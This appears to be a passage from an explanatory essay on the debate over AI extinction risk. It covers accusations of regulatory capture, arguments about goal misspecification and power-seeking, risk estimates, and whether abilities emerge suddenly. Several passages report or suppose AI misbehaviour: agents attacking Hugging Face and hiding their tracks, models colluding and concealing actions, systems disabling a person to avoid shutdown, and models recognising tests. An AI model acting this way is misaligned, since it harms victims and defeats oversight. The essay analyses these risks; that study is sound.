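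He also divides risks into observable and speculative ones, and lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as observable, although those jobs have not yet been lost. His strongest point is that no runaway machine exists, but the evidence has changed since he wrote. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei was citing AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down.

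### A bid to shut out competitors

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with both about extinction. He told a Paris audience in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's French-language report *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He also argues that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it.

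LeCun's accusation is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open-source competitors. A year later he wrote that Amodei had been hyping dangers since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control.

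NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* compares this with Amodei's public statements. Amodei warned senators in 2023 that a company can't monitor or withdraw a model once it has released it openly. But he thought the open models of that time posed limited risks, and in July 2026 he said Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

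LeCun also gives two accounts of Amodei's motives. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. LeCun's other account, that Amodei hypes dangers to outlaw his rivals, does not require Amodei to believe them.

LeCun fears that AI will mediate everything people read or do online. Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Geneva this was a bigger danger than AI behaving badly. With many open models, people could choose among biases as they choose among newspapers. He therefore wants AI to be developed openly, and wants regulation to cover specific applications instead of research.

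Sara Hooker, formerly of Google and now co-founder of the start-up Adaption, shares his concern about who controls the technology. She told NDTV in September 2026 that extinction "isn't a credible risk", and that a few large companies were proposing to set the pace for everyone else. She recalled that Altman had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though it now seems quaint. Her example is a fair reminder that AI companies have raised false alarms, but GPT-2 was far weaker than current systems. Hooker wants a more precise discussion of safety and wider access to AI. She thinks companies that ask for a slowdown should restrain themselves first, but that slowing down would be largely cosmetic because capable models are already in use.

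In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

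Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks calling mass job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence "legitimate things to worry about", though he thinks they have been hyped far beyond the evidence. He objects to a proposed regulator that would test and approve models before release. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices known for their queues. The fear is that only large companies have enough money to wait for approval.

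When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He added that the threat of lawsuits and lost customers already gave them good reasons to be careful. If they didn't slow down on their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season "psyop".

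This is a poor test of sincerity. A company that honestly fears the technology may also fear that a less careful rival will overtake it, and so may want to slow down only if others do. Sacks himself reasons this way about China. He told CBS that the Chinese "will race ahead" if American companies paused (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*).

Trump went further than Sacks. On 14 September 2026, he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He said the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a milder reading from the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who said the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years.

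Trump doesn't dispute that AI is powerful. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that Americans had "just invented" superintelligence and that it was "almost completely good". His administration has also acted at least once as though the dangers were real. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national-security grounds, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone from using the models.

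| Who | What they think is false | Whom they accuse, and of what | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-harms critics | That AI systems are close to all-powerful or have wills of their own | AI companies, of drawing attention from injuries they cause | Accountability for present harms |
| Newport | That language models can lead to superintelligence | OpenAI and Anthropic, of recklessness born of sincere belief | Intervention against those companies, with other AI research left alone |
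| Narayanan and Kapoor | That new abilities would transform the world almost at once | Authors of the pause letter, of neglecting real risks | Stronger defences, and no restriction of AI to a few companies |
| Richards and colleagues | That extinction by AI ranks with pandemics and nuclear war | People who make it a global priority, of misplacing attention | Work on documented harms |
| Mueller | That AGI is a sound idea | Believers in AGI, of distorting policy | Rules for particular uses |
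| El Louadi | That evidence supports runaway self-improvement | Dominant companies, of benefiting from a distraction | Rules on job losses, bias and concentrated computing power |
| LeCun | That language models could threaten humanity | Amodei above all, of trying to outlaw open models | Open models, and regulation of applications |
| Hooker | That extinction is a credible risk | Large AI companies, of dictating the pace to others | Wider access, and self-restraint by those companies |
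| Sacks | That the evidence justifies the level of alarm | Anthropic and OpenAI, of seeking rules that protect them | Product liability and voluntary restraint, without an approval regime |
| Trump | That AI will destroy humanity | Democrats and a wider "conspiracy" | No strong regulation |

### Why the number of accusers proves little

Gebru and Sacks accuse the same companies despite their differences. Their agreement strengthens the accusation only if they mean the same thing by it and have separate evidence for it.

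Technical sceptics and opponents of regulation don't mean the same thing by the charge. Sacks says the companies want regulation because it would protect them, while Gebru says they want to escape it. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the effect, the rules would not protect the companies, and Sacks's theory fails. Newport thinks the companies mostly believe what they say. Even opponents of regulation disagree about whether the warnings are sincere. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* calls most of the people giving the warnings "genuinely sincere".

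Gebru and Sacks could both be right if the companies wanted a system of official approval that replaced their liability in court. Such a system would keep out small rivals and protect the companies from lawsuits by injured people. The companies' lobbying records could support or undermine this claim, but the number of people who dislike Anthropic is not evidence either way.

The accusers don't have much separate evidence either. They draw largely on the same essays, interviews and incident reports. El Louadi relies on Whittaker for part of his case, so he doesn't independently confirm that part. Sacks, writing about the companies' unreleased models, admitted, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

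An accusation is also weak evidence when the accuser would have made it anyway. Trump has called climate change and the Russia investigation hoaxes too, so his use of the word is almost no evidence about AI. Several of the accusers also have something to gain. LeCun's new company raised a billion dollars in March 2026 to pursue an alternative to language models, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that his criticism of those labs isn't "entirely selfless". Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies. Anyone who distrusts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest has the same reason to distrust these denials.

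The accusers also disagree about what the smokescreen hides. A Salon column from September 2026 calls the warnings "an accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch". Sacks might agree with that description, but the column goes on to name climate change as the greatest threat to humanity. Sacks worries instead that Democrats will use AI rules to build a censorship state "turbocharged by superintelligence", which is also a frightening prediction about powerful future AI. If the public stopped thinking about extinction, El Louadi would want new rules for the biggest companies, while Trump would want hardly any.

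Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, accepts half of the charge but draws the opposite conclusion from Trump's. In a statement quoted by Truthout, she said that nobody can trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous, and regulate it strictly.

Agreement among the technical sceptics counts for more on whether the extinction risk is real, because they doubt it for different reasons. Even if language models prove more capable than LeCun expects, a machine would still need people to run its power stations. But each reason still has to be sound, and LeCun's reassurance covers only language models, while his company is looking for a better method.

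## The case for taking the warnings seriously

Most risk researchers claim only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out that AI will escape human control. The philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini review their arguments in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024). They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that the risk is plausible, since they fall well short of proof.

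People who take the warnings seriously argue that training can leave an AI system with goals that nobody chose. Whatever those goals are, the system will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and gains resources. If AI systems also take over AI research, people will have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. They conclude that governments and companies should take precautions before anyone can prove the danger.

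### Goals nobody chose

Engineers don't write a model's goals into it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system attempts a task, receives a score that is only a proxy for what the engineers want, and changes slightly so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Developers sometimes train an AI system with a score that rewards the wrong thing. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. It was rewarded for points, and it learned to collect them indefinitely by steering in circles, so it never finished the race. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible score. Bales and colleagues describe one that had to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept doing so in places with no monsters, where this wasted effort.

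Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2021 essay why smarter systems might make this problem harder. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants sincerely want to help, others will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and a few have plans of their own. All of them can interview well because they know what the child hopes to hear. People who rate a model's answers are in the child's position, since they can reward only what looks good to them.

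The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that errors in training will become catastrophic. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a goal nobody wanted, but would be harmless. He adds that the best-known failures come from very simple systems, whereas language models absorb a lot of human morality from the text they are trained on. He tests this with an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do that, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

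However, a model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task and the means to finish it. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and many tried to cover their tracks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Those agents could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong. Still, Thorstad is right that a large gap remains between the failures on record and the ones people fear, such as an AI giving everyone tumours.

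Alex Turner, a safety researcher who announced in July 2026 that he had quit Google DeepMind, used to make a related objection. In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that developers were unlikely to produce a scheming machine just by enlarging language models and lightly adjusting them with human ratings. A commenter asked about instead training a system for a very long time to achieve particular outcomes in many different settings. Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", because "You train for agency, you might well get agency", though he didn't think it led to doom by default. Companies now want to sell agents, which gives them a reason to train for agency. Turner has since put the chance of catastrophe at about one in three.

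### Staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers. Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart agents would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

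Yann LeCun replies that machines lack the evolved drives that make humans want to survive and dominate. But an agent with invoices to send could delete a shutdown timer without any such drive. Russell made the same point to him in a 2019 Facebook debate, using the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. To add numbers to his example, suppose that a delivered cup is worth 1 and that there is a 1% chance of a bystander switching the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores her and 1 if it disables her first, so it disables her.

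LeCun replied that an engineer would have to be remarkably stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. The calculation partly supports him. If the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 for disabling a person, its expected reward for doing so is only 0.9, so it leaves her alone. But the engineers have to think of everything the robot shouldn't do, and training has to instil the penalties they intended. The argument about survival instincts therefore depends on whether people can reliably control what a system learns to value.

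Turner and colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version of their result, an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on is best for three-quarters of possible goals. If an agent that stays on can choose among ninety-nine outcomes, staying on is best for 99% of goals.

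But training doesn't draw goals at random. Bales and colleagues note that the relevant question is whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have, and that human intentions and training material will shape those goals. Turner himself later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems.

Thorstad also makes a more basic objection, that a system won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Even a system that pursues some power may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back in the same way. Most arguments for existential risk establish only that power is useful, but Thorstad thinks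 they need to show that a system would pursue enough of it for humanity to lose control permanently.

Risk researchers can reply that the warnings don't depend on every system being dangerous. Few people want to rule the world, but some have tried. Bales and colleagues make this point against the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a generally intelligent machine would reflect on its goals and abandon unethical ones. Plenty of intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without abandoning such goals. Software is also easy to copy, so a faulty model could soon be running on thousands of machines. The model wouldn't have to be better than people at everything, either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that to become very dangerous an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities, as CBS News reports.

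This reply assumes less than the claim that "most advanced systems will seek power", but it requires the dangerous system to defeat everyone trying to stop it, including people with AI systems of their own. LeCun expects it to lose. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argues that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the same podcast, objects that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction. A defence against extinction therefore has to be much more reliable than a spam filter, which is good even if it lets through one message in a thousand.

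Developers could also avoid the problem by building powerful AI that has no goals. Bales and colleagues cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that this is possible and desirable. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts things without acting on the world. Even if he succeeds, companies could still build agents, which customers pay for because they act.

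### Less time to catch mistakes

Suppose a hidden fault in a model takes six months to find. If people release a new generation of models every six months, the fault can pass to one more generation before anyone discovers it. If AI systems design their own successors every month, the fault can pass to six generations, and the last of these may be much harder to control than the first.

People might also check less of the work. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that Turner told an audience in New Delhi that a researcher at a leading AI laboratory had described colleagues who no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had a second AI system monitor the first. This is a second-hand anecdote about one unnamed laboratory. But Anthropic acknowledged the general danger in June, when it accepted that people might be more likely to lose control of AI if it could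 improve itself without their help, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is worried by recent cases of models hacking companies, colluding and concealing their actions. He thinks they show that current models are not aligned well enough to build their successors, though he does not consider the cases especially dangerous individually, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*.

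If AI systems can speed up research, they can speed up safety research too. One participant in the discussion under Turner's 2024 post hoped that AI would be able to do safety research at about a human level before developers had to rely on the riskier kinds of training. That may happen, but automated research could improve capability before safety, because capability is easier to measure. Developers can check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but a model that behaves well in a safety test may have recognised that it was being tested.

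The legal scholar Peter Salib has a stranger objection, which Bales and colleagues discuss. A system that wanted to preserve its own goals might refuse to build a smarter successor, because it would face the same alignment problem as its makers and couldn't be sure of controlling the successor's goals. This argument counts against a machine choosing to improve itself in secret, but it is much less reassuring when companies are choosing to have AI build better AI.

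Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has a more practical reason for doubting extinction. In WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*, he expects several smaller disasters to come first, and hopes that a large enough one would make people act. He guesses that AI could already harm tens or hundreds of thousands of people, for example by knocking out a city's power for a week. But he also thinks that a disaster affecting billions could become possible within years, "maybe even months", which wouldn't leave much time to learn from the smaller ones.

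### What "above 10%" means

Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade is not unusual among people who give these warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20% and Amodei at 25%. Amodei's figure, however, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. Turner's one in three covers a catastrophic derailment of civilisation as well as extinction, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), although NDTV's headline presents it as the chance that AI will kill humanity in ten years. Turner called it an intuitive assessment that didn't come from a formal model.

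These numbers are all judgements rather than measurements. An insurer can use records of past floods to estimate a house's chance of flooding this year, but there are no comparable records for superintelligence. The best anyone can do is break the question into parts and judge each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on the risk by 2070, using the six premises that Thorstad criticises. He estimated how likely each premise was if the ones before it were true, then multiplied the estimates. The last two columns below show the effect of changing three of his judgements.

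| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 80% | 40% |
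| The problem grows until humanity loses all power | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 14%** | **under 1%** |

Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. None of the changes in the table is extreme, but the highest total is about eighteen times the lowest. So anyone who quotes such a figure to the nearest percentage point is overstating what they know.

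A rough number can still be useful. Someone who says 10% and someone who says one in a million disagree about whether the danger deserves much attention, and they would still disagree if the first person said 7%. According to The Indian Express' *We need more time* (2026), Engels wrote that he didn't know "the exact probability" of immense harm in the next five years but thought it high enough to make this the world's most important problem. That is honest, and it probably conveys most of what Hubinger's figure does.

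It is harder to decide how much such a judgement should sway anyone else. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join safety teams, where they read the same essays and talk to one another, so ten similar estimates from these teams are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers reached well beyond the safety teams. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. But knowing how AI systems work doesn't make these researchers good at forecasting what society will do with them. NDTV reports Turner as saying that being famous doesn't mean someone knows what they are talking about on this subject. He was criticising Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but the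 remark applies equally to Hinton.

Evidence could help resolve at least part of the disagreement over existential risk. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 209 conclusions about that risk from Fridman's podcast interviews, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. But the podcast leans towards technical arguments, so the finding may not hold for critics such as Meredith Whittaker, whose objection is partly about whose suffering society treats as an emergency.

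### Precaution before proof

Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that people who demand proof have misunderstood how safety works. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat many cases of chest pain as possible heart attacks, knowing that most of the patients will turn out to be fine.

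His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay, the company's managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The engineers had no large trial to draw on either, but the decision whether to launch still had to be made.

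Price suggests holding AI to a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. Hubinger's 10% risk estimate is a million times higher. Even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times Price's limit.

Like the longtermist sums that Müller and Spielkamp criticise, this rule could forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster is bad enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an unarmed mugger who promises an absurdly large reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. Price accepts the general objection but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny. His answer therefore depends on judgements like Hubinger's, though they don't have to be accurate. A critic who wants to dismiss the danger has to be extremely confident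 that all of these experts are wrong, and Price didn't think that Nature's editors, who had called such talk "fearmongering", had the expertise to be that confident.

Price's rule sets a low bar for investigating a risk, but it doesn't settle whether any particular precaution is worth taking. Independent testing has few drawbacks. Halting the largest training runs could delay useful medicines, and licensing them could entrench a few companies, as LeCun fears.

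### Worrying about both

Price also asks why anyone should have to choose between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk. He concedes that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason for the people working on each problem to work together, because decisions about current technology restrict what people can do about future technology.

Turner's record is a fair answer to Timnit Gebru's suspicion that such warnings serve the industry. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that his campaign inside the company began after Department of Homeland Security officers shot people dead in January 2026. He thought it was wrong for Google to sell cloud services to the parts of the department involved. He then fought a military contract that he believed lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and NDTV reports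 that he got more than 250 employees to sign a petition. (Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in weapons without appropriate human oversight.) He resigned over that contract, which is a present harm, and he also thinks there is a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. One man's record can't show that the whole field is like him, but it does show that the same person can worry about both present harms and catastrophe.

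Some of the remedies also overlap. Turner wants independent auditors with real access to AI systems and a legal duty to report incidents. Gebru and her co-authors asked for transparency and accountability when they rejected the pause letter in 2023. Toyama, in an interview with WEMU, makes a proposal that would serve both sides even more directly. He would make the people who develop, release or prompt an AI system personally liable, and probably criminally liable, for the harm it causes, such as suicides. He expects the same law to discourage the carelessness that could lead to something much worse, but he isn't sure it would be enough to control a machine smarter than its makers.

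Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption, security failures and rights violations gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Suppose deepfakes have taught people to distrust all video, and automated decisions have taught them to distrust officials. A cyberattack then cuts off the power during an election, and hardly anyone believes the government's explanation.

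The route to collapse that Kasirzadeh describes is close to the one Müller and Spielkamp accuse longtermists of neglecting, and Price's low bar applies to it as much as to a rogue superintelligence. It is also hard to test, since almost any harm could count as a contribution, and societies have absorbed many harms without collapsing. Whittaker might object that this account still treats a wrongful arrest as important because of what it could lead to. But Kasirzadeh does not say that the arrest matters only for that reason, and the account gives people who care mainly about extinction their own reason to help prevent further wrongful arrests.

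## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

People can prepare for a dangerous ability more easily if they know roughly when to expect it. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes the passage of the March 2023 pause letter that asked laboratories to step back from a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". In April 2023 the American television programme 60 Minutes claimed that AI models were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", according to Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers*. Vice complained that such talk both hyped the companies' products and stoked fears of losing control.

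On 28 April, three researchers at Stanford University posted a paper arguing that many of these sudden abilities were a mirage created by the way researchers scored the models. If the paper is right, one of the three ideas behind the most dire warnings is weaker than it looks, though everyone who repeated it may have been sincere.

### Where researchers saw jumps

Jason Wei, then at Google, led the paper that made the case for emergence, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

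They mostly gathered other researchers' published results and drew a chart for each test. Each dot is one model. Its height shows the model's score, and its position from left to right shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Each step along the bottom multiplies the compute by ten. When an ability is emergent, the scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise well above it as compute increases.

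One of their tests is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The model sees two worked examples and then answers a new question. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 175 billion. The versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, even though the largest of these used dozens of times as much compute as the smallest. The 13-billion-parameter version did much better. LaMDA, a family of Google models, showed the same pattern but stayed near zero until it reached 68 billion parameters.

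In another test, Word in Context, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, means different things in "she sat on the bank of the river" and "the bank refused her a loan". Guessing gets half the questions right, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than that when shown a single example first. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. But Google later got above chance by building a much bigger model, PaLM, with broadly the same design.

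| Test | Model family | First size above chance | Training compute at that size | Next size down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | about 2 × 10²² operations | 6.7 billion |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ | 29 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion |

The Word in Context result is more worrying for anyone who has to forecast what a model will do, because experts had a sensible explanation for why scores stayed flat as models grew, and it was wrong.

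Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later listed every example he could find. Sixty-seven came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that some 450 researchers put together, and 51 came from the MMLU exam. A dozen were techniques rather than tests. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. This didn't beat answering directly until models had roughly 100 billion parameters.

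Scores on dozens of BIG-Bench tests rose steadily with model size rather than jumping, and on dozens more no model beat chance. Size isn't the only factor. Wei and colleagues point to 14 tests on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, perhaps because Google trained PaLM on better data. So there is no fixed size at which a model becomes able to do addition, and a developer can't ensure safety just by limiting the number of parameters.

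Wei and colleagues warn that risks, such as inadvertent deception, might emerge in the same way as abilities. They give no example of a dangerous ability that had appeared suddenly.

### How scoring can create a jump

In the Stanford paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute that language models improve suddenly as they grow, though not that bigger models are better. They argue that a model's chance of getting each small piece of an answer right rises smoothly with size, and that some scoring methods make this smooth rise look like a sudden jump.

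The pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, or a digit or two of a number. A model's average error in predicting the next token, called its loss, tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is a negative number, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. The chance of getting a token right is then e^(−loss). If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, this chance rises from 61% to 78%.

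Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the researcher marks it correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

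The middle column rises gently, but the right-hand column goes from almost nothing to almost everything, even though both describe the same answers from the same models. A researcher who plotted only the right-hand column would think that the ability had appeared suddenly.

A short test makes this worse, because a model that gets 0.6% of whole answers right has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and so seems to lack the ability altogether. On 10,000 questions it would get about 60 right. Another cause, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that developers train very few of the largest models, so the chart has few points where the climb happens.

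The formula is a simplification because it assumes that errors are independent. In real answers they are related, since a model that fails to carry a one in a sum may get several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the assumption is false, but say the formula still matches the general shape of the published jumps.

### Three tests of the explanation

They first returned to arithmetic, asking four versions of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on the longer sums jumped as the models got bigger. They then counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each of the same answers. Bigger models needed fewer corrections, but the jump disappeared.

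They also generated more test questions, and found that even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than chance would explain. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. This is their best evidence, because it contradicts the idea that the ability is absent below some size. The small models could already add a little, but earlier tests had too few questions to detect it.

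However, OpenAI let outsiders query only four versions at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the 13-billion-parameter version that first beat chance at arithmetic in Wei and colleagues' chart falls in that gap. A smooth line through the four points rules out a dramatic leap on the new scale, but it can't show exactly what happened between the last two.

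Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, reasoning that if abilities really jump, a jump should show up under any reasonable scoring method. They found possible jumps under at most five of the 39 scoring methods that the tests' designers preferred. They also found that more than 92% of the BIG-Bench examples on Wei's list came from two methods, exact string match, which gives a mark only for an answer identical to the correct one, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a mark only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

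On a question with two options, a metric called multiple-choice grade gives no marks to a model that assigns the correct option a probability of 49%, and full marks to one that assigns it 51%. The Brier score instead squares the gap between that probability and 1. The two models then score 0.26 and 0.24, where lower is better, so their scores are about as close as their probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues took tests on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored the model with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

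The survey's count of five out of 39 is weaker evidence against real jumps than it seems. Several of the 39 methods measure specialised things such as gender bias, and few tests use them. Exact match and multiple-choice grade are two of the most common ways to score a language model, so we would expect to find many of the jumps there even if they were real. The re-scoring of LaMDA is better evidence because it changes the scoring but not the model.

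Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some of the jumps are due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tests, and they estimate about 40 scoring methods and ten families of models. Those figures multiply to about 88,000 combinations, not the roughly one million they state. Someone who looks through that many charts will find a few sudden rises, however the models' abilities grow.

In the last test, the researchers tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose programs that work with images because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in those. One kind of program compresses a small photograph into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. As they enlarged the program, its average error fell smoothly. But when they counted only the photographs it reconstructed to within a strict error limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump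 in a program that recognises handwritten characters, by giving credit only when it got several in a row right.

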